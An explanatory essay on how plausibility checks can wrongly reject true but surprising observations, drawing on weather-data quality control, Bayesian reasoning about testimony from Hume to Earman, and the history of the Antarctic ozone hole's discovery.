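# When plausibility checks reject true but surprising observations

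## What is a plausibility check, and how can it go wrong?

A plausibility check is a rule, program or person that judges a report by how likely its content is, before or instead of examining the evidence for it. Weather services run such checks on thermometer readings, banks on payments and hospitals on prescriptions. Engineers build them into aircraft and, more recently, into AI systems. People use these checks mostly to save work. Reports are often wrong, there are far too many to investigate one by one, and a wildly unlikely value is a quick sign that something has broken.

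A plausibility check can go wrong because some very unlikely things do happen. In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records in western Canada and the north-western United States by as much as 5°C. The maintainers of HadISD, a worldwide archive of weather-station records, ran their automated quality control on that month's data and then looked at Agassiz, a station in British Columbia near the town with the highest temperatures. According to HadISD's *The June 2021 North American Heatwave and v3.1.2.202106p* (2021), the software had removed the peak readings of 27 to 29 June. The maintainers thought those readings were probably valid, and released the month's data with a note that the flags were a mistake.

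Weather records are a good place to start, because the people who keep them publish their rules and sometimes count their errors.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest plausibility check is a fixed range. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes the tests that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) applies to more than 1.5 billion daily readings from over 40,000 stations. One test flags any temperature below −89.4°C or above 57.7°C, the world records at the time. It mostly catches wrong units and placeholder codes for missing data. Limits this wide will almost never flag a true reading, but they would also accept 40°C in Greenland. A narrower test therefore uses each station's own history, and flags any temperature six or more standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) from the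 station's average for the time of year. Thule, in Greenland, reported a minimum of −19.4°C on 12 June 1975, against an average of −1.2°C and a standard deviation of 2.43°C. The test flags this reading because it is 7.5 standard deviations below the average.

A check can also compare a reading with a forecast. Vernier, an AI model from November 2026, sharpens US weather forecasts from a 3 km grid to a 100 m one and is trained on weather station readings. Before training it, Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Vernier*) compared each station reading with a government weather model's estimate for the same hour, and discarded readings that differed from the estimate by more than six standard deviations of the usual gap. A fixed range can reject readings from a real heatwave, but this check accepts them if the weather model estimated the heatwave correctly. However, Vernier is meant to learn the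 local detail that the 3 km model misses, such as wind over a ridge or cold air in a valley, and the filter discards the readings that differ most from that model's estimates. It removed at most 0.15% of the hourly values of any variable, and most of those presumably came from broken sensors.

Some checks compare a reading with neighbouring or duplicate sources, such as other weather stations or other sensors on an aircraft that measure the same quantity. NOAA's version uses three to seven neighbouring stations within 75 km. It flags a temperature whose departure from the local normal differs by at least 10°C from every neighbour's departure on that day, the day before and the day after. The check includes the adjacent days because observers assign their readings to calendar days in different ways. This kind of check handles a regional heatwave well, but it does worse with events confined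 to one place and can't help if the neighbours share the fault.

The last kind of check judges a report by its source's past record. The World Meteorological Organization's *Data Quality Monitoring* describes the organization's monthly lists of land stations, ships and buoys with suspect reports. Shah and colleagues also screen whole station records. If a station's wind speed stays below 1 metre per second for 95% of a year, they assume the sensor is sheltered or dead and drop its wind data for that year. This rule removes 6.7% of all wind hours, far more than any of their tests on single readings. A bad record is a fair reason to doubt a source's next report, but it is little help in judging whether that particular report is true. A poor station is also sometimes the only one in its valley, so rejecting its reports can leave no observations there.

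### Rejecting, flagging and down-weighting

To reject a report is to exclude it. To flag it is to keep it with a warning, and to down-weight it is to use it with reduced influence. HadISD does some of each. Dunn, Willett and colleagues (2012), in *HadISD*, flag values and do not delete them. A flagged value leaves the main data stream but stays in a separate field, from which a user can restore it. This is better than deletion, though anyone who only opens the main stream loses the reading just the same. (A warning that nobody acted on also figures in the much-retold story of satellites and the Antarctic ozone hole.)

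The software down-weights extreme values when it calculates what is normal for a station. It first replaces every value below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the value at that percentile, a procedure called winsorizing. If a station's 95th percentile is 30°C, a reading of 42°C counts as 30°C in the average, so it still raises the average, but not by much.

How a check responds to a suspicious reading can matter a great deal, as it did at Agassiz. HadISD's outlier test fits a bell curve to a station's past readings for the month and sets a threshold in the tail. A reading beyond the threshold gets a tentative flag if other readings fill the space between it and the rest, and agreement from neighbouring stations can lift that flag. If there is an empty gap instead, the flag is firm and neighbouring stations cannot lift it. The peak readings at Agassiz received firm flags.

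In a follow-up post, HadISD (2021) traced the cause to how the software built the curve. To keep its thresholds steady from month to month, the software used only complete years, up to the end of 2020. It therefore left out the less extreme hot hours of June 2021, which would have filled the gap. The maintainers' fix sets tentative flags in such cases. It also allows for a lopsided curve, which cut the tentative flags at Agassiz to fewer than ten but moved the cold-side threshold inwards, so a very cold June there would be more likely to draw flags.

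Dunn and colleagues had met this problem earlier, when they first tried their tests on 167 stations in the British Isles. The tests removed true extremes documented in official records, and the team had to retune the tests.

### Two ways to be wrong

| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts it | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| The check rejects it | false rejection | correct rejection |

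A false rejection is a true report that a check excludes or causes people to ignore. A false acceptance is a false report that a check lets through. Meteorologists tend to call the first a false positive and the second a false negative, because "positive" means that the check has flagged a report as an error.

A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more good readings. For each test, NOAA's designers chose the threshold that caught the most errors while keeping wrong flags to at most one in five. The finished system flags 0.24% of all values, about 3.6 million, and Durre and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of those flags are wrong, which would be 36,000 to 72,000 good readings. Most flags come from tests for inconsistency, such as a daily maximum below the same day's minimum, and almost none of those are wrong. But roughly one in ten flags is wrong for the outlier and neighbour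 tests, which flag values because they are surprising.

Those estimates come from people reviewing samples of flagged values, about 2,000 readings in all. The reviewers consulted a scan of the observer's original form where one existed. Otherwise, they often had to decide whether the value seemed "reasonably plausible", and counted the flag as wrong if it did. This judgment is a second plausibility check, so a true reading that also seemed implausible to the reviewer would be counted as a correctly caught error. The estimates of wrong flags are therefore probably too low for the strangest readings.

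### A million readings

Suppose a network sends 1,000,000 temperature readings. Ten are real extremes, 50 are false extremes caused by faults, and the other 999,940 are ordinary and correct. Without any check, a scientist studying extremes would find 60 in this record, 50 of them false. Plausibility checks are meant to prevent this, and it would be a mistake to conclude from their failures that we should have none.

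A check that rejects all 60 is right about the 999,940 ordinary readings and the 50 false ones, which is 99.999% of all readings, but it is wrong about every real extreme. Accepting everything would be right 99.995% of the time, so the check that rejects every real extreme has the higher overall accuracy. The two scores are close because almost all the readings are ordinary ones that nobody doubted.

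Ten of the 60 rejections are wrong, or 17%, so the check would pass if the limit were one in five. But it rejected all ten of the real extremes, so measuring the share of real extremes lost reveals a failure that the share of wrong rejections can hide.

In 1884 John Finley, a US Army sergeant, announced that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were correct. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports that 100 of the 2,803 forecasts predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were correct. Also in 1884, a critic named Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Yet Finley's forecasts had skill. They caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, while 100 warnings issued at random would have caught about two.

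Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Stephenson considers a missed tornado generally more damaging than a false alarm. But according to NOAA, the army's General William B. Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

### How surprise and evidence combine

Bayes' rule is the standard tool for judging how likely it is that a particular extreme reading is correct.

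The prior probability of an event is how likely someone judged it to be before the report arrived. A doctor might give an elderly patient an 80% chance of having a certain disease. The base rate is the share of cases in a stream that are of a given kind, and it is often the best available prior. In the network above, the base rate of real extremes is 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. A test result that turns up in 72% of sick people and 7% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of about 10.

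Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with a prior probability of 80%, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 4 to about 41, or a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old man with a prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves the probability below 5%.

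The thermometer case is a more extreme version of the younger patient's. Suppose a real extreme always produces an extreme reading, and a fault produces one about once in 20,000 readings when there is no real extreme. An extreme reading then has a likelihood ratio of about 20,000, which is strong evidence. But the prior odds of a real extreme are about 1 to 100,000, so the odds after the reading are still only about 1 to 5. The reading is probably a fault, and a check that rejects such readings will be right about five times out of six.

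But rejecting the reading immediately removes the chance to investigate it. Suppose a nearby station also shows extreme heat in 9 out of 10 real cases, but in only 1 out of 100 cases where the first reading was a fault. Agreement from the nearby station then has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds that the reading is real from 1:5 to 18:1, or about 95%. A rule that accepts only confirmed extremes would keep nine of the ten real ones and accept an average of 0.5 false ones. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if whatever broke the first thermometer did not also break the second. Still, the firm flags at Agassiz exclude this sort of evidence.

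The prior can be wrong too. A station's past readings predict its next one well only while the climate stays the same. One fix that HadISD's maintainers considered was to stop using readings from 1931 in determining what was normal in 2021.

When only a few readings are in dispute, people can investigate each one. Several stations in Oregon met or passed the state's all-time record of 119°F in the same heatwave, and NOAA (2022) describes how a committee investigated individual sites. In Washington, a committee accepted a new state record of 120°F and rejected hotter readings from another set of instruments. Fox 13 Seattle's *120 degrees from historic June heat wave confirmed as Washington statewide heat* reports that those instruments stood near roads and rivers, with the temperature sensors mounted above a metal housing and close to a solar panel. The committee found the readings too extreme,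 but it could also give a physical reason why they would run hot. Nobody can investigate 1.5 billion readings this way, which is why the automated checks exist.

### When to disbelieve, and how to know what was lost

Anyone using a plausibility check has to decide how improbable a report must be before they disbelieve it. Bayes' rule gives the general form of the answer, but the specific answer depends on an error model, which describes how often reports are wrong and which wrong values they tend to take. This applies to human testimony as well as to thermometer readings.

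The other is how anyone can know which true readings a check has rejected. The ten real extremes in the example were labelled, but a real network's operators would see 60 rejected readings with no labels. One common way to test a check is to plant artificial errors in the data and count how many it catches. But Durre and colleagues (2008) point out that this is a poor way to count the valid readings a check rejects, since the flagged values will be a mixture of planted errors, real errors and good data. Testing a system on held-out data doesn't reveal these losses either if the same filter has cleaned that data. Shah and colleagues apply the same exclusions to Vernier's training and test readings, so if the filter removed a true gust of wind, Vernier's error figures won't reflect it.

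## How improbable must a report be before it should be disbelieved?

Philosophers and mathematicians argued about this question in the eighteenth century, mostly by debating miracles. Miracles were a good test case because they are about as improbable as a reported event can be, and almost all the evidence for them was testimony.

### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argued as follows.

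1. Experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person believes things in proportion to the evidence. If a hundred past cases point one way and fifty the other, the wise person subtracts the smaller number from the larger and holds the conclusion with whatever confidence remains.
2. Trust in witnesses also comes from experience. People believe testimony because they have usually found that it matches the facts, and they believe it less when witnesses contradict each other, hesitate or have something to gain.
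3. When a witness reports something very unusual, these two kinds of experience conflict. Witnesses are usually right, but such things seldom happen. The more unusual the event, the less the testimony is worth.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature. Uniform experience has established those laws, so the case against a miracle is as complete as any case from experience can be.
5. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even "more miraculous" than the event.

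The second half of the essay argues that no testimony in history has been this good. People enjoy surprise and wonder, believers may lie for a holy cause, and miracle stories tend to start in places where nobody can check them.

Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because water had never frozen in his experience. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", but that very strong testimony could still have changed his mind. In a footnote, Hume explains that the prince had no experience of water in cold climates, so ice was extraordinary to him but not contrary to the laws of nature.

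In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman replies that this distinction doesn't help. Every inference from experience goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. If uniform experience is a full proof, then any exception has a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. Earman thinks the prince should have noticed that steam condenses and molten metal hardens as they cool, and given ice a small probability instead of none. A plausibility check has the same flaw when no later evidence can overturn it, as with the firm flags at Agassiz.

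### Price's reply

Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes's death, answered Hume in *Four Dissertations*. Price objected mainly to step 3, because very improbable things happen all the time and people rightly believe ordinary reports of them.

Newspapers mostly print uncommon facts. Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times out of three and carries nine stories of this kind, such as someone reaching the age of 100, a death by lightning, or the birth of triplets. Each event is much rarer than an error in the newspaper. A reader who rejected all nine stories for that reason would reject about six true ones.

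Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet one ordinary report is enough to convince people of it. A reader who believed only events more probable than a mistaken report could never believe a lottery result.

Price's newspaper argument depends on what he assumes about the newspaper's record. If two-thirds of its stories about rare events have turned out to be true, that figure already accounts for how rare the events are, so there is no reason to deduct anything more. But the record only covers stories of the same kind, so a newspaper that is usually right about triplets could still be usually wrong about sea monsters.

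Price went further and claimed that improbability alone never weakens an honest witness's report. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten says that someone drew a black ball from a heap. Price held that the odds are nine to one that the ball was black, whether one ball in three is black or one in a hundred. This is wrong, and the reason shows what is missing from both Hume's argument and Price's.

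### The missing quantity

Suppose a witness reports that x happened. The report can come about in two ways:

- x happened, and the witness reported it correctly. If p(x) is the prior probability of x and e is the chance that a report is wrong, this has probability (1 − e) × p(x).
- Something else happened, the witness got it wrong, and the wrong report happened to be x. If q(x) is the chance that a wrong report would say x, this has probability of about e × q(x). (Strictly, it should also be multiplied by 1 − p(x), but for a rare event that is almost 1.)

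Comparing the two gives

odds that the report is true = (1 − e) × p(x) : e × q(x)

The formula assumes that the witness is equally likely to make a mistake whatever happened. The important term, q(x), describes which wrong reports tend to occur, which can't be determined from e alone.

Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning number of a million-ticket lottery 1% of the time, and that misprints are random. Any given number has a one in a million chance of winning, and a misprint has the same chance of showing that number. These probabilities cancel, so the odds that the report is true are 99 to 1. The odds would be the same with a billion tickets, because both probabilities would fall equally.

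An equally improbable story might be one that liars and fantasists like to tell, so that it makes up one in ten of all wrong reports. With the same 1% chance of error, the odds that the story is true are 0.00000099 to 0.001, or about 1 to 1,000. The odds differ from those in the previous case only because q(x) has risen from one in a million to one in ten.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through both kinds of case in *On the Probability of Testimonies*. In the first, a witness announces the number of a ticket drawn from an urn. In the second, the urn holds one white ball and many black ones, and the witness announces that a white ball was drawn. With 999 black balls and a witness who is right nine times in ten, Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) gives a probability of 9/1008, less than 1%, that the ball was white. A witness who misreports a black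 ball can only say "white", so q(x) is 1, whereas one who misreports a numbered ticket has 999 wrong numbers to choose from.

Price's heaps of balls are like Laplace's second urn, because anyone who misreports a white ball must call it black.

| Heap | Price's odds that the ball was black | Odds from the error model |
|---|---|---|
| 67 white, 33 black | 9 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 90 white, 10 black | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
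| 99 white, 1 black | 9 to 1 | 1 to 11 |

Price's answer for the last heap would be right if the witness mistook a white ball for a black one only about once in a thousand times, but that contradicts the assumption that the witness is wrong one time in ten. Earman concludes that improbability weakens testimony in some cases but not in others, so the same witness is credible about the lottery but not about the single black ball.

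### Improbable and surprising

Price came close to finding q(x). He noticed that people would readily believe a report that number 1500 was drawn first in a lottery, but would hesitate if the report said number 1, although the two are equally improbable. He explained this by the temptation to deceive, since people have a motive to make up striking stories to get attention.

His other examples keep the event the same and change only whether a false report would be likely to take that form. People who have bet that a certain number will come out first will be suspicious if someone who knows about the bet reports that it did, but they will believe the same report from a stranger who knows nothing about it. A man who claims to have heard his own age, the day of the month and the year come out together will be disbelieved. If he only passes on the numbers, and his listeners spot the coincidence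 themselves, they have no special reason to doubt him.

The philosopher Paul Horwich distinguished surprising events from merely improbable ones in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). An improbable event is surprising if it also casts doubt on the assumptions that made it look improbable, because some rival account that wasn't absurd to begin with would make it much more likely. Every sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million if the coin is fair. Twenty heads in a row is surprising because a two-headed coin would produce it every time. Someone who initially saw a one-in-a-million chance that the coin had two heads should now think it about as likely as not. A particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails is just as improbable, but it isn't surprising, because it rules out a two-headed coin and raises no other suspicion.

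But a surprising report doesn't always count against the witness. If number 1 is reported as the first ticket drawn, someone may have invented the story, or the tickets may not have been mixed. In the second case, the report is true and the prior probability was wrong. A record temperature reading can likewise mean that the thermometer is broken or that the climate has changed. Checking what else each explanation predicts helps in choosing between them.

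A faulty sensor often produces particular values, such as a placeholder code for missing data or the same number hour after hour. A reading that matches one of these patterns deserves much more suspicion than an equally rare reading that no known fault tends to produce. An automated check that measures only the distance from the average can't distinguish the two.

### How much of Hume's argument survives

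Earman thinks Hume's maxim in step 5 is either false or trivial. It is trivial if it means that a report must be more likely true than false before anyone should believe it, because nobody ever disagreed with that. Hume's contemporary George Campbell had already said that the maxim was certainly true, but that no truth announced so solemnly had ever been less significant.

But the maxim can be read in a way that makes it both true and useful. The "falsehood" of a report could mean that the witness is wrong in any way, which has probability e, or that the witness is wrong and tells this particular story, which has probability e × q(x). In the lottery example, the probability of any error is 1 in 100, far higher than the one-in-a-million chance of the result. On the first reading, people would have to reject every reported lottery result, and Price was right to attack the maxim. On the second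 reading, the report passes because the probability of this exact misprint is only 1 in 100 million, which is smaller than the probability of the result. Hume's maxim is then very nearly the formula above.

In *Hume's Beautiful Argument* (2019), the philosopher Keith Parsons still admires the simplicity and power of Hume's argument. Charles Babbage set out to show in *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838) that testimony could prove a miracle, but even he accepted Hume's maxim at once and thought nobody would ever refute the main argument.

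The second half of Hume's essay also seems stronger on this analysis, because it is about e and q(x). He gives an example that involves nothing supernatural. When two young people of similar standing in a country town are seen together twice, the whole neighbourhood soon says they are engaged. An engagement isn't improbable, but Hume says that sensible people ignore such rumours until better evidence confirms them, because people enjoy telling the news and spread it whether or not it is true. He thought that the same pleasure, combined with religious enthusiasm, produced most reports of miracles. If so, q(x) for miracles is high, and his distrust of ordinary testimony about them was reasonable.

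Hume overreached when he turned this into a general rule. Earman compares two of Hume's imaginary cases. In one, authors in every language and travellers from every country agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600. Hume says philosophers ought to accept this as certain. In the other, the court, the doctors and Parliament all agree that Queen Elizabeth died and came back a month later to rule for three more years. Hume says he would not believe it. He adds that if anyone used such a story to support a new religion, sensible people should "reject it without farther examination".

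Earman objects that a high error rate among religious witnesses in general may not apply to a particular group of them. Some believers think faith shouldn't depend on miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record, so they might rarely be fooled. The only way to tell whether a witness is one of them is to examine the witness, which Hume's rule forbids.

In a letter of 1761, Hume asked whether a man of sense runs after every silly tale of witches, hobgoblins or fairies to study the evidence. Earman, who doesn't believe reports of alien abduction, has a good deal of sympathy with this point. Limited time is a fair reason to leave a story uninvestigated, at the risk of missing a true one, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

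### What more witnesses add

Independent witnesses can overcome a very low prior probability. In the example of the story that liars favour, each witness is 990 times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false (0.99 divided by 0.001). One witness raises the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A second raises them to about even, and a third to about 970 to 1.

Babbage used this kind of reasoning against Hume. He estimated from human experience that the odds against a dead man's return to life are 200 billion to 1. Six independent witnesses who are each wrong once in a hundred times would all be wrong only once in a trillion times, which is five times less probable than the miracle. Even if every wrong report would be this same story, so that q(x) is 1, the formula gives odds of about 4.7 to 1 in favour of the miracle, close to Babbage's figure.

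Earman shows that the witnesses needn't even be reliable in the ordinary sense, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose people would report a miracle 70% of the time when one occurred and 60% of the time when none did. One person's report would be very weak evidence, but if 90 such people testified independently and all reported a miracle, their combined testimony would outweigh a prior of one in a million.

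All of this assumes that the witnesses are independent, meaning that once it is settled what really happened, one witness's report makes another's neither more nor less likely. They are not independent if they have talked to each other, read the same article or copied from the same source. Independent witnesses to a real event will still usually agree, and two liars may separately pick the same popular story, which q(x) already allows for.

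If three witnesses are all repeating one source, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. Even a small chance of a shared source weakens their combined evidence almost as much. The last column of this table assumes a 1% chance that all the witnesses are repeating the same source and a 99% chance that they are fully independent.

| Witnesses | Independent | One shared source | 1% chance of a shared source |
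|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | about even | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 970 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 |

Three witnesses would make the story almost certain if they were known to be independent, but a 1% chance that they share a source leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against it. More witnesses of the same kind can't improve these odds, because almost all the remaining doubt is about whether they do share a source. It would be more useful to find out where the first three heard the story.

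The weak point in Babbage's calculation is the assumption that his six witnesses are strangers to one another, because the trillion-to-one figure depends entirely on it. Doubt about whether witnesses are independent is also why Earman isn't persuaded by the number of people who describe alien abductions. Many of them draw similar creatures and tell similar stories about medical examinations, which he takes as a sign that they have seen the same television programmes. He says hundreds of millions of witnesses wouldn't convince him, but a piece of a flying saucer might. Physical evidence can also be wrong, but not in the same way as a story picked up from television.

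### When stronger evidence makes people more suspicious

In a telepathy experiment reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess 37,100 cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck alone would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, but the experimenters reported 9,410. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the result in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. The score is almost 26 standard deviations above the average for guessing. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, and the prior probability of telepathy weren't extremely small, its probability after the experiment would begin with more than 100 nines after the decimal point.

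Jaynes still didn't believe it, because there were other explanations. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out Stewart's bad days or faked the whole thing, or Stewart might have used a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes. Any of them could have produced the reported score as easily as telepathy could, so the score rules out luck but isn't evidence for telepathy over deception.

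Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at about one in 10 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior for some kind of deception was one in a thousand. The experiment leaves the odds between them unchanged, at 10 million to 1 in favour of deception. It raises the probability of telepathy a thousandfold, to one in 10 million, but it raises the probability of deception from one in a thousand to near certainty. A higher score would only rule out luck more firmly. Jaynes adds that later evidence supported deception in this case.

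Jaynes noticed that the same reasoning can lead people to disbelieve someone who is telling the truth, as had happened to him. He and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method for estimating the frequencies in signals, such as those from magnetic resonance experiments. He thought people would have immediately believed a claim of a 50% improvement in resolution. But the improvement was many times larger, and readers found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. They eventually convinced people by giving away their software, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

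More impressive results from the authors would not have reduced the suspicion of fraud. The free software helped because doubters could run their own tests, which a fraudulent claim would probably have failed. The statistician Persi Diaconis (1978) recommended a similar check for research on extrasensory perception. The flaws in these experiments are hard to see in published records, and skilled observers in the room have often found them, so he suggested that magicians and psychologists attend regularly.

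Extra evidence is useless against deception in Jaynes's example, and in other cases it can do harm. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when witnesses agree too well. It takes its error rates from experiments on police line-ups, in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he or she was present, and would have picked a particular innocent suspect about 13% of the time. It then assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that 90% of witnesses in a biased line-up choose the suspect, guilty or not.

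If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, to about 52% with thirteen. Honest witnesses make many mistakes, so in a fair line-up all thirteen would pick out a guilty suspect only about once in 5,000 times. In a biased line-up they would all pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Their unanimity is therefore strong evidence that the line-up was biased, in which case their choices don't depend on whether the suspect is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

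Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient rule of Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all 23 judges voted to convict. Their model justifies the rule statistically, although the Talmud's own reason concerns allowing another day to find points for the defence. They also point out that judges who discuss a case don't vote independently, so the exact curve shouldn't be taken too seriously.

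The drop in confidence happens only when honest sources would often disagree. In the earlier table, honest witnesses to a true event report it 99% of the time, so three of them agreeing is not suspicious. A possible shared source limits what they can prove, but it doesn't make their agreement count against the report. Gunn and colleagues describe the same kind of limit in cryptography. A standard test of whether a number is prime accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should bring the risk down to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month, there is a chance of about 1 in 4 trillion that a memory error will make the program accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated risk. Further rounds on the same computer won't reduce it, but error-correcting memory will.

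A related paradox arises when evidence would have been easy to improve. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) models weak and strong experiments on the same hypothesis, and finds conditions in which another favourable result makes the hypothesis less likely. If a decisive test is easy to run but supporters of the hypothesis keep offering weak ones, the decisive test may have failed. Psychologists have found that weak evidence for a claim can make people less convinced of it, and have usually treated this as an error of judgment, though sometimes it may not be.

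### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

The idea behind this slogan is older than Hume's essay. Earman quotes the pamphleteer Peter Annet, who wrote that an extraordinary history should have "more than common proof". Earman regards this as a platitude that everyone in the debate accepted.

By the formula, a report is more likely to be true than false when

(1 − e) ÷ (e × q(x)) > 1 ÷ p(x)

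The left side is the strength of the evidence, and the right side grows as the event becomes less probable. So the slogan is correct if "extraordinary evidence" means a report that would be extremely unlikely if the claim were false. A one-in-a-million claim needs a report that is at least a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

But evidence this strong can look ordinary. The newspaper's one-line lottery report is 99 million times more likely if the number came out than if it didn't. The slogan is misleading if people take it to mean that every improbable claim needs a distinguished witness, a special investigation or many reports. Many reports may be worth little more than one if they share a source.

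No level of improbability alone is therefore enough to justify disbelief. If a source is wrong 1% of the time and an event has a prior probability of one in a million, the report is probably true when q(x), the fraction of the source's errors that would produce this particular report, is below about 1 in 10,000. If the source is wrong 10% of the time, q(x) must be below about 1 in 110,000.

The difficult part is estimating q(x). For a lottery, it follows from how misprints happen, and for a sensor, an engineer can often list the common faults. For rare events that only people have witnessed, there may be very few reports that have been proven false, and Hume and Earman could disagree about religious witnesses partly because neither had counted such reports. The estimate can also be circular. If someone assumes that all past reports of an event were false and estimates from them how often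 people invent such reports, the figure will be too high if some of those reports were true. The next true report will then look even less believable.

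## What happens in science to observations that do not fit?

When a NASA satellite recorded low ozone readings over Antarctica, the software marked them as doubtful but kept them, according to the NASA scientists who processed the data. They say a sudden rise in the number of marked readings alerted the team. People often cite the ozone hole as a true observation that was discarded. In that version, the satellite recorded the hole for years while software deleted the low readings as errors, and NASA recovered them only after British scientists announced the discovery in May 1985.

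### The ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units (DU), where 100 DU would make a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. By the early 1980s, they expected chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, to reduce ozone very slowly. Bhartia and McPeters, two members of the NASA team, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that models predicted a global loss of about 1% per decade.

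Some of these models described the atmosphere only at 30° north. The British team complained in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) that people often accepted such results as global estimates by default. Like Hume's Indian prince, those people were judging a cold place by what happens in a warm one.

The TOMS instrument on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite made about 50 million ozone measurements a year. It measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and software calculated how much ozone would account for that light. To keep the calculation stable, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, so the software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range.

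The plausibility check flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units (DU) as a possible error. McPeters defended this threshold in a letter that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. The flag was therefore partly a judgment that such readings were unlikely and partly a warning that the method had no reference data for them.

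In June or July 1984, the team processed the readings from October 1983 and found a jump in the number flagged for low ozone. Bhartia and McPeters say that people noticed within hours. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was years past its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with the only ground data they had, from a trusted station at the South Pole. The satellite showed less than 180 DU, but the station reported about 300, which was normal.

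The South Pole station's readings from late 1983 were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986) described these readings as erroneous and beyond correction when they published the station's long-term record in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*. The British station at Halley Bay had good readings, but it didn't send them to the shared archive in Canada that NASA used.

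In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data directly to the NASA team, which matched the satellite measurements. That December the team submitted a summary to a conference in Prague. Farman and colleagues published the Halley Bay results in *Nature* in May 1985. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley Bay was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. NASA showed its first map of the hole at the Prague conference in August 1985.

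There had been other warnings. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British team, wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm values around 200 DU at Halley Bay. The letter went to a group that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team in Maryland. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from Syowa, another Antarctic station, at a conference in 1984. According to a reader's comment beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), people there told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration.

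In his letter, McPeters traces the myth to an interview on the American television programme *NOVA*, in which a colleague who wasn't processing ozone data at the time gave a wrong answer. Pukelsheim had heard a version that blamed robust statistics, methods that limit the influence of outliers. Schmidt, a climate scientist, had often repeated the standard story before looking into it.

### What caused the delay

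| Period | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June or July 1984 | 8–9 months | slow computers and no digital link to carry the data |
| June or July to October 1984 | 3–4 months | wrong readings from the South Pole |
| October to December 1984 | 2 months | preparing a conference summary |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 months | waiting for the conference |

The flag caused very little delay, if the NASA scientists are right about how quickly they noticed it. It may even have saved time, since a few weeks of strange values over one continent would have been easy to miss among 50 million measurements. But the standard profiles covered too narrow a range, so to map the hole, the team had to extend those for 200 and 250 DU to lower totals. The extended profiles had slightly wrong shapes, though the resulting errors were small.

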